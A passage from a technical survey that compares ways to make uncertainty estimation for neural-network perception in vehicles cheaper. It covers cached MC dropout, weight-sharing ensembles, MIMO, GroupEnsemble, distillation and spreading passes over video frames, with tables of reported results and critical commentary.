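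Chen and colleagues compare the energy that different hardware needs to classify one digit image with LeNet-5 and three dropout samples.

| Hardware | Power | Time per image | Energy per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop processor (Intel Core i9-9900K) | 205 W | 1.26 ms | 0.258 J |
| Graphics card (Nvidia RTX 2080) | 236 W | 0.57 ms | 0.134 J |
| Earlier FPGA design (2022) | 43.6 W | 0.32 ms | 0.014 J |
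| Chen and colleagues' FPGA design | 4.4 W | 0.89 ms | 0.004 J |

Chen and colleagues took the processor and graphics card figures from the earlier work. Their design used about a thirtieth of the graphics card's energy. The gap would probably be smaller for a camera network, because LeNet-5 leaves most of a graphics card idle while the card still draws power.

The two FPGA designs are a closer comparison. The earlier one was 2.8 times as fast but drew ten times the power, so it used more than three times the energy per image. Chen and colleagues attribute its high power draw to heavy use of the chip's resources and frequent transfers to external memory. In their own design, moving data on and off the chip took 17% of the total power, which they attribute to running several sample circuits at once. If both designs meet the deadline, the slower one is the better choice for a vehicle with a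 tight power budget.

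## How can the memory and time be reduced?

Ten dropout passes often repeat the same early computation ten times, and each member of a deep ensemble stores a full set of weights. Developers can avoid much of this duplication by repeating only the last layers of the network, letting ensemble members share weights, or replacing the repeated passes with a single one. Most of these methods also limit how much the predictions can disagree, so they can make the uncertainty estimate worse.

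### Dropout only near the output

Everything before the first dropout layer gives the same result on every pass. If dropout is only in the late layers, the software can run the early part once, store (cache) its output, and repeat the rest with new masks. If a share $f$ of the time for one pass comes before the first dropout layer, $S$ samples take

$$L\,\bigl(f + (1-f)\,S\bigr)$$

With $f = 0.9$, $L = 10$ ms and $S = 10$, the total time is 19 ms instead of 100 ms. The predictions are the same as those from ten full passes with the same masks. The speedup cannot exceed $S$ or $1/(1-f)$, so with $f = 0.9$ it stays below ten for any number of samples.

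Azevedo, de Jong and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic-YOLO*, applied this to YOLOv3, a detector that scores a fixed grid of candidate boxes. They put dropout before each of the last two convolutional layers in the detector's three output heads and drew ten samples. They averaged the boxes before removing overlaps, so the removal step had no more boxes to compare than in the ordinary detector. They report that, with a small number of samples, the total computation is close to that of a single pass. They consider dropout the best trade-off between computation and robustness for detectors, although they cite earlier experiments in which deep ensembles gave the best results.

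Rock, Azevedo and colleagues (2021), in *On Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for Resource-Constrained Mobile Applications*, timed the idea on the four ARM processor cores of an Nvidia Jetson Nano, a small device. Their network separated people from the background in 640 by 640 pixel images. It ran the early layers once, then computed three dropout samples of the late layers as a batch. The Dice score in the table is twice the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the sum of their areas.

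| Method | Time | Dice | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.9 s | 0.791 | 0.035 |
| Deep ensemble, three members | 2.7 s | 0.889 | 0.007 |
| MC dropout, three full passes | 2.8 s | 0.855 | 0.013 |
| MC dropout, cached | 1.4 s | 0.855 | 0.013 |

Caching halved the time for MC dropout, which corresponds to an $f$ of about 0.7 in the formula. The ensemble still segmented better and had a lower calibration error, but it took almost twice as long as cached dropout.

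Rock and colleagues also dropped whole feature maps, the grids of values that each convolution filter produces. The software can then skip the dropped maps and the matching parts of the next layer's filters instead of multiplying by zeros. At a dropout rate of 75%, the next convolution needs about a quarter of the arithmetic. Their preliminary tests gave a speedup of up to 3.8 times. Lower rates save much less. The configuration they preferred for segmentation dropped 30% of the maps in operation, which by the same reasoning allows a speedup of at most 1.4 times.

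That configuration used a dropout rate of only 10% in training. On strongly corrupted CIFAR-10 images, calibration improved considerably when the rate in operation was 10 to 50 percentage points higher than in training. With 10% in training and 30% in operation, dropout matched or beat a three-member ensemble on both accuracy and calibration. But the dropout network had three times as many channels per layer as an ensemble member, which gives a convolutional layer about nine times as many weights. The dropout network was therefore probably about three times as large as the whole ensemble, so the result doesn't show that dropout can match an ensemble with less memory.

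### Where the time goes, and what late dropout misses

On an FPGA, caching can also reduce memory traffic. In *FPGA-based Acceleration for Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks*, Fan, Ferianc and colleagues kept the cached features in on-chip memory instead of sending them to external memory and back. They timed an image classifier, ResNet-18, and a video classifier, R3D-18. The last column gives the value of $f$ for which the formula matches the measured saving.

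| Network | Layers with dropout | Samples | Without cache | With cache | Implied $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Last half | 100 | 45.0 ms | 32.0 ms | 0.29 |
| ResNet-18 | Last two-thirds | 50 | 22.5 ms | 18.9 ms | 0.16 |
| R3D-18 | Last half | 100 | 5,101 ms | 687 ms | 0.87 |
| R3D-18 | Last two-thirds | 50 | 2,550 ms | 772 ms | 0.71 |

With dropout in the last half of the layers, caching made the video network more than seven times as fast but the image network only 1.4 times as fast. The first half of the layers apparently takes most of the time in the video network and less than a third in the image network. A developer can therefore estimate the saving better by timing the part before the first dropout layer than by counting layers.

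Fan and colleagues also measured how the number of dropout layers affects quality. The table below shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a dropout rate of 0.25. The last column is the average entropy of predictions on random noise, which should be high. Its maximum for ten classes is 2.30 nats (a unit of entropy like the bit, but based on natural logarithms).

| Layers with dropout | Samples | Time | Accuracy | ECE | Entropy on noise |
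|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last only | 3 | 0.47 ms | 92.8% | 4.9% | 0.36 |
| Last only | 8 | 0.50 ms | 92.9% | 4.7% | 0.38 |
| Last two-thirds | 3 | 1.20 ms | 90.0% | 1.1% | 1.05 |
| Last half | 100 | 32.0 ms | 91.1% | 2.7% | 1.27 |

Five more samples from the last layer added only 0.03 ms, but they hardly changed the uncertainty estimate. Putting dropout in two-thirds of the layers nearly tripled the entropy on noise and cut the calibration error by more than three-quarters, but lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. Accuracy doesn't always fall. In a larger network, ResNet-34, dropout in half the layers with 50 samples gave higher accuracy than three samples from the last layer (71.8% against 69.6%) and a much lower calibration error (4.0% against 18.1%), but took 19 ms instead of 0.9 ms.

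These results are evidence against Njieutcheu Tassi's conclusion that a single dropout layer near the output is enough. They are consistent with the earlier objection that dropout applied only there can miss errors in the layers before it.

*Efficient Monte-Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Quantification* (Srinivasan, 2025) proposes splitting the model to speed up MC dropout, and its preliminary analysis suggests a potential speedup of 25 to 33 times. If the speedup came entirely from not repeating the early layers, a 25-fold speedup would need more than 25 samples. With 100 samples, the part that runs only once would have to take 97% of the time for one pass. This is plausible for dropout in the last layer, but that placement reacted least to noise in Fan and colleagues' experiments.

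### Ensemble members that share weights

BatchEnsemble reduces the memory of an ensemble by storing one weight matrix $W$ per layer and two short vectors, $r_m$ and $s_m$, per member. Member $m$ multiplies each shared weight by one number for its input and one for its output:

$$W_m = W \circ (s_m r_m^{\top})$$

The circle means multiplication entry by entry. The product $s_m r_m^{\top}$ is a rank-one matrix, meaning that all its rows are multiples of one another. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, five separate members store 5 million weights, while BatchEnsemble stores 1.01 million numbers. The software never has to build $W_m$, because it can scale the inputs and outputs of the shared layer instead:

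$$W_m x = s_m \circ \bigl(W (r_m \circ x)\bigr)$$

Because of this sharing, the members can't learn unrelated sets of weights as the members of a deep ensemble can, but they can still strengthen or weaken each input and output.

Ahmed, Hefenbrock and Tahoori (2024), in *Tiny Deep Ensemble*, share even more. Their method copies only the normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside a network to a standard range and then apply a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. Member $m$ has its own values:

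$$y_m = \gamma_m\,\frac{z-\mu_m}{\sigma_m} + \beta_m$$

Ensemble members can share most of their weights and differ only in their normalisation layers. In a ResNet-32, the parameters other than ordinary weights and biases make up only about 1% of the total, so a five-member ensemble of this kind needs about 4% more weight memory than a single network. A developer can train the full network once, freeze its weights, and then retrain the normalisation layers from new starting values for each member. A developer can also train all members together.

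Ahmed and colleagues give the same latency for a batch of members as for a single network, reasoning that the method needs no additional computation. This can only hold while the processor has idle capacity. After the first normalisation layer, each member has different activations, so every later convolution has to process $M$ different inputs. Sharing weights reduces storage and memory reads but not this arithmetic. In the earlier example, with 100 MB of weights and 150 MB of activations, sharing weights reduces the memory for five members from 650 MB to about 254 MB if they run in sequence. If they run as a batch, it falls only from 1.25 GB to about 854 MB, because the activations still take up 750 MB. The same limit applies to BatchEnsemble, which Ahmed and colleagues found to be up to twice as slow as their method because of the extra scaling.

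Copying only the normalisation layers gave little of the accuracy gain expected from an ensemble. For a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.37% with one member and 94.38% with fifteen. On CIFAR-100, results with fifteen members ranged from a gain of 0.8 points for one architecture to a loss of 1.2 for another. Five members segmented road scenes from the CamVid dataset about as well as one. For comparison, Njieutcheu Tassi's full ensemble of large networks gained 4 points on CIFAR-10.

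Ahmed and colleagues report a larger relative rise in uncertainty from familiar to unfamiliar images than with a deep ensemble, MC dropout or BatchEnsemble. This measure depends heavily on the starting level. A method whose entropy rises from 0.05 to 0.5 shows a tenfold increase, while one whose entropy rises from 0.4 to 1.6 shows only a fourfold increase, even though it ends up much less certain.

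On ten small regression datasets, however, the method of Ahmed and colleagues had a higher (worse) negative log-likelihood than a deep ensemble every time, for example 5.05 against 2.83 for protein structure and 7.63 against 3.35 for the release years of songs. They call their method slightly worse on some datasets, although several of the gaps are large, and explain that they trained it to minimise the size of the errors, not the negative log-likelihood. A team that needs reliable distances with error bars should test this method carefully before replacing a deep ensemble with it.

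Klein's ten-head network, timed earlier, shares every layer except the last. The heads all receive the same features, so ordinary training may lead them to similar answers. Klein adds a repulsion term to the training loss to push their predictions apart. A developer can apply this method to an existing network by fine-tuning, and it gave the fastest inference of all the uncertainty methods in his comparison. However, the shared features never vary, which is also the weakness of late dropout.

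Masksembles share weights by replacing dropout's random masks with a small fixed set. The developer generates $M$ masks before training, and each ensemble member keeps its own mask in training and in operation. The overlap between the masks controls how similar the members are. If the masks are identical, all members are the same network, while masks with no units in common give $M$ separate, smaller networks. The method stores one set of weights and needs $M$ forward passes, like MC dropout with $M$ samples. Fixed masks also make the output repeatable, which can matter for certification.

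### Several small networks inside one

Packed-Ensembles fit several members into one network by cutting connections between channels. An ordinary convolution connects every input channel to every output channel, so with $C$ channels on each side the number of weights is proportional to $C^2$. A grouped convolution splits the channels into $M$ groups with no connections between them, and each group acts as a separate member. If the developer also makes the whole layer $\alpha$ times as wide, the number of weights is proportional to

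$$M\left(\frac{\alpha C}{M}\right)^2 = \frac{\alpha^2 C^2}{M}$$

Doubling a layer's width and splitting its channels among four ensemble members keeps the number of weights the same, and a single pass gives four predictions. Each member has only half as many channels as the original layer, so this works best if the original network was larger than its task required. The activations take twice as much memory because there are twice as many channels. The amount of arithmetic stays about the same, but the running time also depends on how well the hardware handles grouped convolutions.

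A multi-input multi-output (MIMO) network contains several ensemble members without fixed partitions between them. During training, it receives several unrelated images at once and predicts a separate output for each. Features from one image don't help with the others, so training encourages largely separate paths through the network. In operation, every input receives the same image, and one pass produces several predictions. The method relies on spare capacity in the network. *Probabilistic MIMO U-Net*, by Baumann, Roßberg and Schmitt, cites evidence that developers can remove 70% to 80% of a network's parameters without much effect on its predictions.

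Baumann and colleagues adapted MIMO to tasks that predict a value for every pixel. Their network has a separate encoder and decoder for each member, with a shared core between them. The members learned at different speeds, so the researchers gave more weight to those that were falling behind. This cut the mean error from 0.026 to 0.020. The table compares the final version with other methods on depth estimation in indoor photographs. Lower is better in every column. The calibration error here compares predicted ranges with how often the true values fall inside them.

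| Method | Predictions | Weights | Time | Mean error | NLL | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMO | 2 | 7.4 million | 4 ms | 0.020 | −3.39 | 0.008 |
| MC dropout | 5 | 7.4 million | 14 ms | 0.020 | −3.13 | 0.047 |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 37.2 million | 14 ms | 0.012 | −4.04 | 0.030 |

MIMO was fast and well calibrated, but the ensemble's mean error was 40% lower and its negative log-likelihood was much better. Baumann and colleagues closed some of the gap by giving both inputs the same image during part of training. With a 70% chance of repetition, the mean error fell to 0.014, but the two predictions disagreed less and the calibration error rose to 0.047. A second experiment on estimating vegetation from satellite radar images suggests that spare capacity runs out quickly. Going from two members to four raised the mean error from 0.121 to 0.129.

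The indoor network's uncertainty rose about as much as the ensemble's on driving scenes. But streets look very different from indoor rooms, so this is an easier test than recognising an unusual object on an ordinary road. Two predictions also give only a rough estimate of the spread at any single pixel.

### Groups of queries in a transformer detector

Of the methods in this section, GroupEnsemble has the most detailed results on street scenes. It works with detectors derived from the Detection Transformer (DETR), which use a set of learned vectors called object queries instead of a fixed grid of candidate boxes. An encoder turns the image into features, and a decoder uses these features to turn each query into one box with a class and a score. The queries exchange information with each other through self-attention.

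An existing training method, Group DETR, trains the decoder with several groups of queries at once to speed up learning. Each group learns to detect all the objects on its own, but developers normally keep only one group after training. Yang, Popović and colleagues (2026), in *GroupEnsemble*, keep them all:

1. The encoder processes the image once.
2. The decoder receives five groups of queries. A mask blocks self-attention between queries in different groups, so the groups can't influence one another.
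3. Each group produces a complete set of detections.
4. The software groups detections that have the same class label and an overlap (IoU) above 0.7.
5. Each resulting cluster becomes one object. The software averages its boxes, giving more weight to confident ones, and uses their spread as the uncertainty in position.

In practice, the researchers process the groups as a batch, which has the same effect as the mask but uses less memory. With five groups of 300 queries, batching reduces the number of query pairs in a self-attention step from 2.25 million to 450,000.

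The confidence of each object is the highest score in its cluster multiplied by the share of groups that found it. If three of the five groups detect a cyclist and the highest score is 0.9, the final confidence is 0.54. This accounts for missed detections, which the earlier merging rules handled badly. If the groups disagree about whether an object is a pedestrian or a post, the software still reports two objects in one place, but with reduced confidence for both.

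Yang and colleagues measured quality mainly with probability-based detection quality (PDQ). For each detection matched to a real object, PDQ combines the probability given to the true class, $Q_L$, with a score for how well the uncertain box fits the object's pixels, $Q_S$. It then divides the sum over all matches by the number of correct, missed and false detections:

$$\mathrm{PDQ} = \frac{\sum \sqrt{Q_S\,Q_L}}{N_{\text{correct}} + N_{\text{missed}} + N_{\text{false}}}$$

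If a detector finds eight objects with a combined score of 0.5 each, misses one and reports one that does not exist, its PDQ is 4/10, or 40%. Unlike the average uncertainty of detected objects, PDQ gets worse when the detector misses an object.

The next table shows results on Cityscapes (urban street scenes), the same scenes with dense simulated fog, and COCO. D-ECE is a version of ECE for detectors. The combined method runs the five query groups with dropout switched on in the decoder. The weights are for Cityscapes, and the times cover only the decoder.

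| Method | PDQ, street | PDQ, fog | PDQ, COCO | D-ECE, street | D-ECE, fog | mAP, street | Decoder time | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 9.4 | 9.5 | 9.7 | 11.8 | 17.1 | 37.8 | 10.7 ms | 43.2 million |
| MC dropout | 18.9 | 17.7 | 17.4 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 38.5 | 18.4 ms | 43.2 million |
| Deep ensemble | 19.3 | 17.5 | 19.1 | 9.8 | 12.1 | 38.8 | 53.4 ms | 89.3 million |
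| GroupEnsemble | 18.8 | 17.2 | 16.8 | 10.4 | 14.4 | 38.7 | 18.4 ms | 43.5 million |
| GroupEnsemble with dropout | 21.4 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 10.4 | 14.0 | 39.2 | 18.4 ms | 43.5 million |

GroupEnsemble alone had a slightly lower PDQ than MC dropout on all three datasets, but slightly better calibration. Combining GroupEnsemble with MC dropout gave the best PDQ on both street-scene datasets and matched the deep ensemble on COCO. The deep ensemble had the lowest calibration error throughout, and its lead was largest in fog, where a vehicle most needs reliable confidence estimates.

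Yang and colleagues used the same frozen encoder for every method to isolate the effect of the decoder, so they trained only the deep ensemble's decoders and output layers separately. A full ensemble of five separate detectors would have about 216 million weights instead of 89 million. Its members could also disagree about the image features, so it might have given better uncertainty estimates.

The ensemble's decoding took longer partly because its five decoders ran one after another, while the other methods ran their five predictions as a batch. Yang and colleagues batched MC dropout by copying one query group five times and applying different random masks to each copy, and it took exactly as long as GroupEnsemble. Running the ensemble's decoders in parallel might have narrowed the gap.

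On the researchers' workstation graphics card, each extra group added about 2 ms to the decoder's 10.7 ms. A vehicle processor with less idle capacity could slow down more. The encoder runs only once, so the relative increase for the whole detector is smaller than the one in the table. If the encoder took 30 ms, one ordinary pass would take about 41 ms and GroupEnsemble about 48 ms, while five complete detectors run in sequence would take over 200 ms. More groups gave better estimates. PDQ on street scenes rose from 17.5 with three groups to 19.7 with nine, but most of the gain came from the first three.

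The merging rule had a larger effect than the choice between GroupEnsemble, MC dropout and the deep ensemble. When Yang and colleagues used the mean score of each cluster as its confidence, GroupEnsemble's PDQ on street scenes fell from 18.8 to 16.2 and its calibration error rose from 10.4 to 14.1, worse than the single network. The three methods differed by 0.5 points of PDQ on these scenes.

PDQ also penalises the single network for reporting boxes without any uncertainty in position, which may explain much of the jump from 9.4 to almost 19. Giving every box the same fixed uncertainty might also raise the score, but the comparison doesn't include that baseline, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from identifying the doubtful boxes. Kahn and colleagues ran this kind of check on their collision-avoiding robots by replacing the measured spread with a constant.

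### Estimating uncertainty in one pass

Another way to avoid sampling is to calculate the mean and variance of each value inside the network directly. In the version that Klein implemented for embedded processors, every weight and activation has a mean and a variance. If a layer computes $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$ and all the terms are independent, then

$$\mathbb{E}[y] = \sum_i \mu_{w_i}\mu_{x_i} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Var}[y] = \sum_i \left(\sigma_{w_i}^2\mu_{x_i}^2 + \mu_{w_i}^2\sigma_{x_i}^2 + \sigma_{w_i}^2\sigma_{x_i}^2\right)$$

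The output of a ReLU unit no longer follows a normal distribution, so the method replaces it with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. For example, an input with mean 0 and variance 1 gives an output with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34.

The result has no sampling noise, but the independence assumption can make the variance wrong. If two features are copies of one uncertain value with variance 1, their sum has variance 4, but the formula gives 2. Features in a vision network often depend on the same pixels, so such errors are likely. The method also stores two numbers for each weight and activation, and it gained almost nothing from batching in the earlier timings.

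With distillation, the ensemble is needed only during training. The developer trains a deep ensemble, then trains a single student network to reproduce its uncertainty estimates, and installs only the student in the vehicle. *Efficient Estimation and Exploitation of Predictive Uncertainties in Deep Learning-based Machine Vision* (Landgraf, 2025) presents DUDES, a method of this kind for semantic segmentation. According to the thesis, DUDES greatly reduced inference time while preserving the quality of the uncertainty, even when the test images came from a different domain. A later version, EMUFormer, handles segmentation and depth together. On street and indoor scenes, its uncertainty estimates were comparable or superior to those of a deep ensemble, with about a tenth of the computation.

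However, a student's uncertainty is a learned prediction. An ensemble's members can disagree about an object that was absent from their training data, but the student has to predict that disagreement from what it learned on its training images. If it misclassifies a horse-drawn cart as a car, it may also reproduce the low uncertainty that the ensemble had for cars. Developers should therefore compare the student with its ensemble on kinds of objects that were missing from the distillation data.

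### Savings and losses by method

These methods were tested on very different tasks. GroupEnsemble and distillation have results on street scenes, and MIMO has results on indoor depth and satellite radar. Rock and colleagues tested cached dropout on images of people, but the detailed figures on how many layers need dropout come from small images. Klein's timings and the comparison of BatchEnsemble with Tiny-Deep Ensemble also used small images. Tiny-Deep Ensemble has road-scene results too, but those figures measure accuracy, and only example images show the uncertainty.

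In the table, $W$ is the weight memory of one ordinary network and $A$ is its activation memory. The activation column assumes that the predictions run at the same time. Methods with $M$ passes can also run them in sequence, which needs activation memory of about $A$.

| Method | Passes per image | Weight memory | Activation memory | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout with caching | Early part once, late part $S$ times | $W$ | Stored features plus $S$ late parts | Same as uncached; a three-member ensemble did better (Rock and colleagues), and last-layer dropout reacted weakly to noise (Fan and colleagues) |
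| BatchEnsemble | $M$ | Slightly over $W$ | $MA$ | Smaller relative rise in uncertainty on unfamiliar images than Tiny-Deep Ensemble (Ahmed and colleagues) |
| Tiny-Deep Ensemble | $M$ | About $1.04W$ for five members | $MA$ | Little gain in accuracy; worse NLL than a deep ensemble on ten regression datasets (Ahmed and colleagues) |
| Masksembles | $M$ | $W$ | Up to $MA$ | Depends on mask overlap; more overlap means less disagreement |
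| Packed-Ensembles, four members at double width | 1 | $W$ | About $2A$ | Depends on spare capacity, since each member has half the channels |
| MIMO | 1 | $W$ | About $A$ | Well calibrated with two members, but much less accurate than a deep ensemble on indoor depth (Baumann and colleagues) |
| GroupEnsemble, five groups | 1, with a larger decoder batch | About $1.01W$ | Encoder once, decoder five times | PDQ slightly below MC dropout; best on street scenes when combined with it (Yang and colleagues) |
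| Means and variances | 1 | About $2W$ | About $2A$ | No sampling noise, but errors where features are correlated |
| Distillation | 1 | About $W$ | About $A$ | Comparable to or better than a deep ensemble on street and indoor scenes (Landgraf) |

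## Can the passes be spread over successive camera frames?

A camera on a moving car films the same sign, pedestrian or lorry in many frames before the car passes it. A system can therefore run one pass per frame instead of several, with a different ensemble member or a new dropout mask each time, and compare the results over the last few frames. This takes about as much computation per frame as a single network, and the ensemble members don't have to share weights. However, the passes no longer receive the same input, so their outputs can also differ because the scene has changed.

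### Dropout samples that follow the motion

Huang, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for Semantic Segmentation in Videos*, ran one dropout pass per frame and averaged the results over time. A pixel that shows a cyclist in one frame may show road in the next, so their method estimates optical flow, the movement of each pixel between frames, and shifts the old average along with it. If $O_t$ is the new prediction and $W(P_{t-1})$ is the shifted old average, the new average is

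$$P_t = \alpha\,O_t + (1-\alpha)\,W(P_{t-1})$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, each new frame reduces the weight of every earlier one by a fifth. After many frames, the average has about as much random error as an equally weighted average of nine independent samples.

Optical flow is often wrong for fast objects and for objects that disappear behind others, so the average mixes predictions for different things. To detect these errors, Huang and colleagues also shift the previous image along the flow and compare it with the new one. Where a pixel differs by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, they raise $\alpha$ to 0.7. This reduces the mixing, but makes the average at that pixel only about as precise as an average of two samples. The uncertainty estimate is therefore least precise for fast and newly uncovered objects.

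The table shows their results for Tiramisu, a large segmentation network, on the CamVid road scenes.

| Method | Time per frame | Mean IoU | Accuracy on poles | Accuracy on cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 samples on every frame | 11.72 s | 64.0 | 49.6 | 52.3 |
| 5 samples on every frame | 1.17 s | 62.4 | 49.2 | 55.0 |
| 1 sample per frame, fixed $\alpha$ | 0.37 s | 62.3 | 40.6 | 46.7 |
| 1 sample per frame, adjusted $\alpha$ | 0.37 s | 62.4 | 42.2 | 49.8 |

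Huang and colleagues claim that their method is ten times as fast as taking five samples per frame, but these times give a factor of about three. With adjusted $\alpha$, the mean IoU is the same as with five samples, but accuracy is 7 points lower on poles and 5 on cyclists, probably because thin and moving objects are the hardest to align. With SegNet, a smaller network, estimating the flow took 0.13 seconds per frame, compared with 0.04 for the segmentation itself.

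Averaging over frames affected mutual information, which measures disagreement, more than total entropy, which measures total uncertainty. Huang and colleagues ranked the test frames by uncertainty and by actual error, then compared the two rankings using a score that is 1 when they are identical. With SegNet and total entropy, ordinary MC dropout scored 0.65 and the fixed-$\alpha$ version scored 0.63. With mutual information, the scores were 0.67 and 0.53.

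### An ensemble in rotation

Meding, Bodin and colleagues (2023), in *You can have your ensemble and run it too*, spread a deep ensemble over time instead. Most of them worked at Zenseact, a Swedish company that develops driving software. Their method, Deep Ensembles Spread Over Time (DESOT), works as follows:

1. Train $M$ members separately on single images, as for any deep ensemble. Training doesn't require video.
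2. Track each object from frame to frame and cut it out of every image.
3. Run the first member on the first frame, the second on the next, and so on, starting again after the last member.
4. Average the class probabilities over the object's frames. In a continuous video, average over a fixed number of recent frames.

If $\sigma(t)$ is the member that runs on frame $t$, the prediction after $T$ frames is

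$$\bar p = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{\sigma(t)}(x_t)$$

Over 11 frames, DESOT makes 11 passes, while a full ensemble of five makes 55. DESOT still has to store every member, but it doesn't have to keep them all in working memory at once. In the earlier example, the software has time to load the next member between frames, so it needs 350 MB of memory instead of the 650 MB needed for all five. Meding and colleagues also expect that at least two members may have to be in memory together.

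The DESOT experiments used traffic signs and a ResNet-18. *Predictive Performance and Calibration of Deep Ensembles Spread Over Time*, a master's thesis by Bodin and Meding (2023) at Chalmers University of Technology, describes the data in more detail. The test set has 29,359 sequences of 11 image crops at 15 frames per second, so each sequence lasts two-thirds of a second. The MC dropout network also made only one pass per frame, at a dropout rate of 0.2 that the researchers had no time to tune. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well MC dropout would have done with the usual several passes per frame.

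All values in the table are percentages except the number of passes. The F1 score combines missed and false classifications and weights every class equally, so rare signs count as much as common ones. The last column covers 625 sequences of signs with at most 500 training examples per class.

| Method | Passes per sequence | Accuracy | F1 | ECE | Accuracy on rare signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
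| Single network, one random frame | 1 | 94.85 | 70.42 | 0.21 | 87.42 |
| Single network, all frames | 11 | 97.34 | 81.12 | 2.88 | 87.70 |
| MC dropout, one pass per frame | 11 | 97.10 | 76.79 | 4.03 | 85.52 |
| DESOT, five members | 11 | 97.60 | 83.26 | 2.25 | 89.53 |
| Deep ensemble, five members | 55 | 97.64 | 82.73 | 2.25 | 89.41 |

DESOT used a fifth of the passes and was about as accurate as the full ensemble. But most of the improvement over one frame came from averaging over frames, which a single network can also do. Rotating the members reduced the error rate further, from 2.66% to 2.40%. The reduction was larger for rare signs, at 1.8 percentage points, but that is only about 11 sequences.

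A randomly chosen frame is also a weak baseline, because it often shows a small, distant sign. Bodin and Meding found that averaging over the whole sequence did not beat classifying the last frame alone. The sign is usually largest in that frame, and a person had drawn the box around it. A vehicle always has the latest frame, so using earlier ones may improve accuracy only slightly.

Calibration got worse for every method that averaged over frames. Bodin and Meding had fitted the temperature scaling on single frames, and averaging lowers confidence further. They consider their calibration results on familiar signs inconclusive.

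### Signs that belong to no known class

The dataset has a class called "NotListed" for signs that fit no other category, such as destination signs. Bodin and Meding left this class out of training and measured the mean entropy of the predictions on it. The values below are in bits, without temperature scaling.

| Method | One frame | Sequence of 11 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1.19 | 2.10 |
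| DESOT, five members | 1.19 | 2.53 |
| Deep ensemble, five members | 2.04 | 2.66 |
| MC dropout, one pass per frame | 1.98 | 3.00 |

On one frame, DESOT is the same as a single network. Over a sequence, its entropy came close to the full ensemble's. MC dropout had the highest entropy, but a useful method must also keep entropy low for familiar signs. The researchers therefore tested how accurately entropy separated familiar from unlisted signs, choosing a threshold for each method on half of the sequences and applying it to the other half. Accuracy was 89.5% for the single network, 91.0% for MC dropout and 91.9% for both DESOT and the full ensemble.

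Temperature scaling, which fits one number, brought the single network to 91.6%, while DESOT stayed at 91.9%. This simple correction therefore gave the single network nearly all of DESOT's advantage on this test. The thresholds also relied on examples of the unlisted signs, and a developer would have no such examples of an unforeseen object.

The thesis lists the same mean entropy, to three decimals, for DESOT and the full ensemble after temperature scaling, both with five members and with ten. Such a match is unlikely for methods that average different predictions, so the evaluation or the table may contain an error. The equal calibration errors in the previous table also come from temperature-scaled networks and need the same caution.

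### A sliding window over street scenes

Vogt, Buehler and Schutera (2023), in *Defensive Perception*, used one dropout pass per frame for street-scene segmentation, as part of a safety envelope that monitors the network. They call the method Rolling Monte Carlo Dropout. It adds dropout after every two-dimensional convolution of a trained network and keeps the predictions for the last $n$ frames. For each pixel, the software calculates the share $v_i$ of those frames in which class $i$ had the highest score. The uncertainty is

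$$u = 1 - \frac{e^{v_{\max}}}{\sum_i e^{v_i}}$$

The sum includes only classes that came first in at least one frame. With three frames, $u$ is 0 if all the predictions agree, 0.42 if one differs and 0.67 if all three differ. The uncertainty of the whole image is the mean over its pixels.

The method doesn't correct for motion as Huang and colleagues did. It relies on successive frames being nearly identical, so the window must get shorter as the car goes faster or the frame rate falls. Vogt and colleagues describe this limit but give no formula for it. One simple rule is to let the car travel at most a distance $d$ between the first and last frames of the window. At speed $v$ and $f$ frames per second, this gives

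$$n \le 1 + \frac{f\,d}{v}$$

If $d$ is 1 metre, a 30-frame-per-second camera provides three usable frames at 50 km/h but only one at 130 km/h, with no second frame to compare it with.

Vogt and colleagues tested the method on 20 driving videos recorded at 30 frames per second and simulated lower frame rates. The table shows the mean uncertainty.

| Passes or frames | Ordinary MC dropout | Rolling, 30 frames per second | Rolling, lowest frame rate |
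|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.022 or 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.058 |
| 9 | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.118 |

The paper's text gives two different values for three ordinary passes, so the effect of rolling with three frames could range from negligible to a 50% increase. The comparison with nine ordinary passes is clearer. Both methods use nine predictions, so the difference of 0.030 at 30 frames per second must come mostly from changes between frames. This difference is nearly half of the rolling value, and the share rises to 70% at the lowest frame rate.

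The videos had no labels, so Vogt and colleagues could not check whether the rolling estimate was higher where the segmentation was wrong. They found that uncertainty correlated with error in a different test, which used five ordinary passes on individual images.

They describe the saving in computation as quadratic, because three frames need nine ordinary passes but only three rolling ones. However, the number of passes per frame falls from $n$ to one, which is a linear saving. The system may also need a second pass without dropout to produce the segmentation. Vogt and colleagues argue that the dropout pass can also produce it, since the network's error stayed at 0.21 for dropout rates up to 0.4. But average error can stay the same while accuracy falls on small objects such as distant pedestrians, which cover few pixels.

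### How late the disagreement arrives

If five ensemble members take turns processing frames at 20 frames per second, the fifth member processes its first image of a new object 0.2 seconds after the first member does. In that time a car travels about 7.2 metres at 130 km/h, or 2.8 metres at 50 km/h. The delay hardly matters for a lorry 200 metres ahead, but it uses up part of the time available for braking when a child steps out from between parked cars.

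A newly visible object has had only one pass, so its disagreement is zero. A planner that treats zero as agreement would rely most on a detection when the system has the least evidence about it. The perception software could avoid this by reporting how many members have processed the object, or by treating every new object as uncertain. It could also run all five members on new objects and rotate them afterwards, but that would require as much computation as a full ensemble whenever many objects appear at once, such as at a busy junction.

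Averages also lag behind real changes. Suppose a traffic light turns from green to red, and every member classifies every frame correctly with full confidence. With a window of five frames, the average gives green the higher probability for the first two red frames and switches to red on the third, 0.1 seconds after the first. A full ensemble run on each frame separately would output red immediately.

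### A changed scene looks like disagreement

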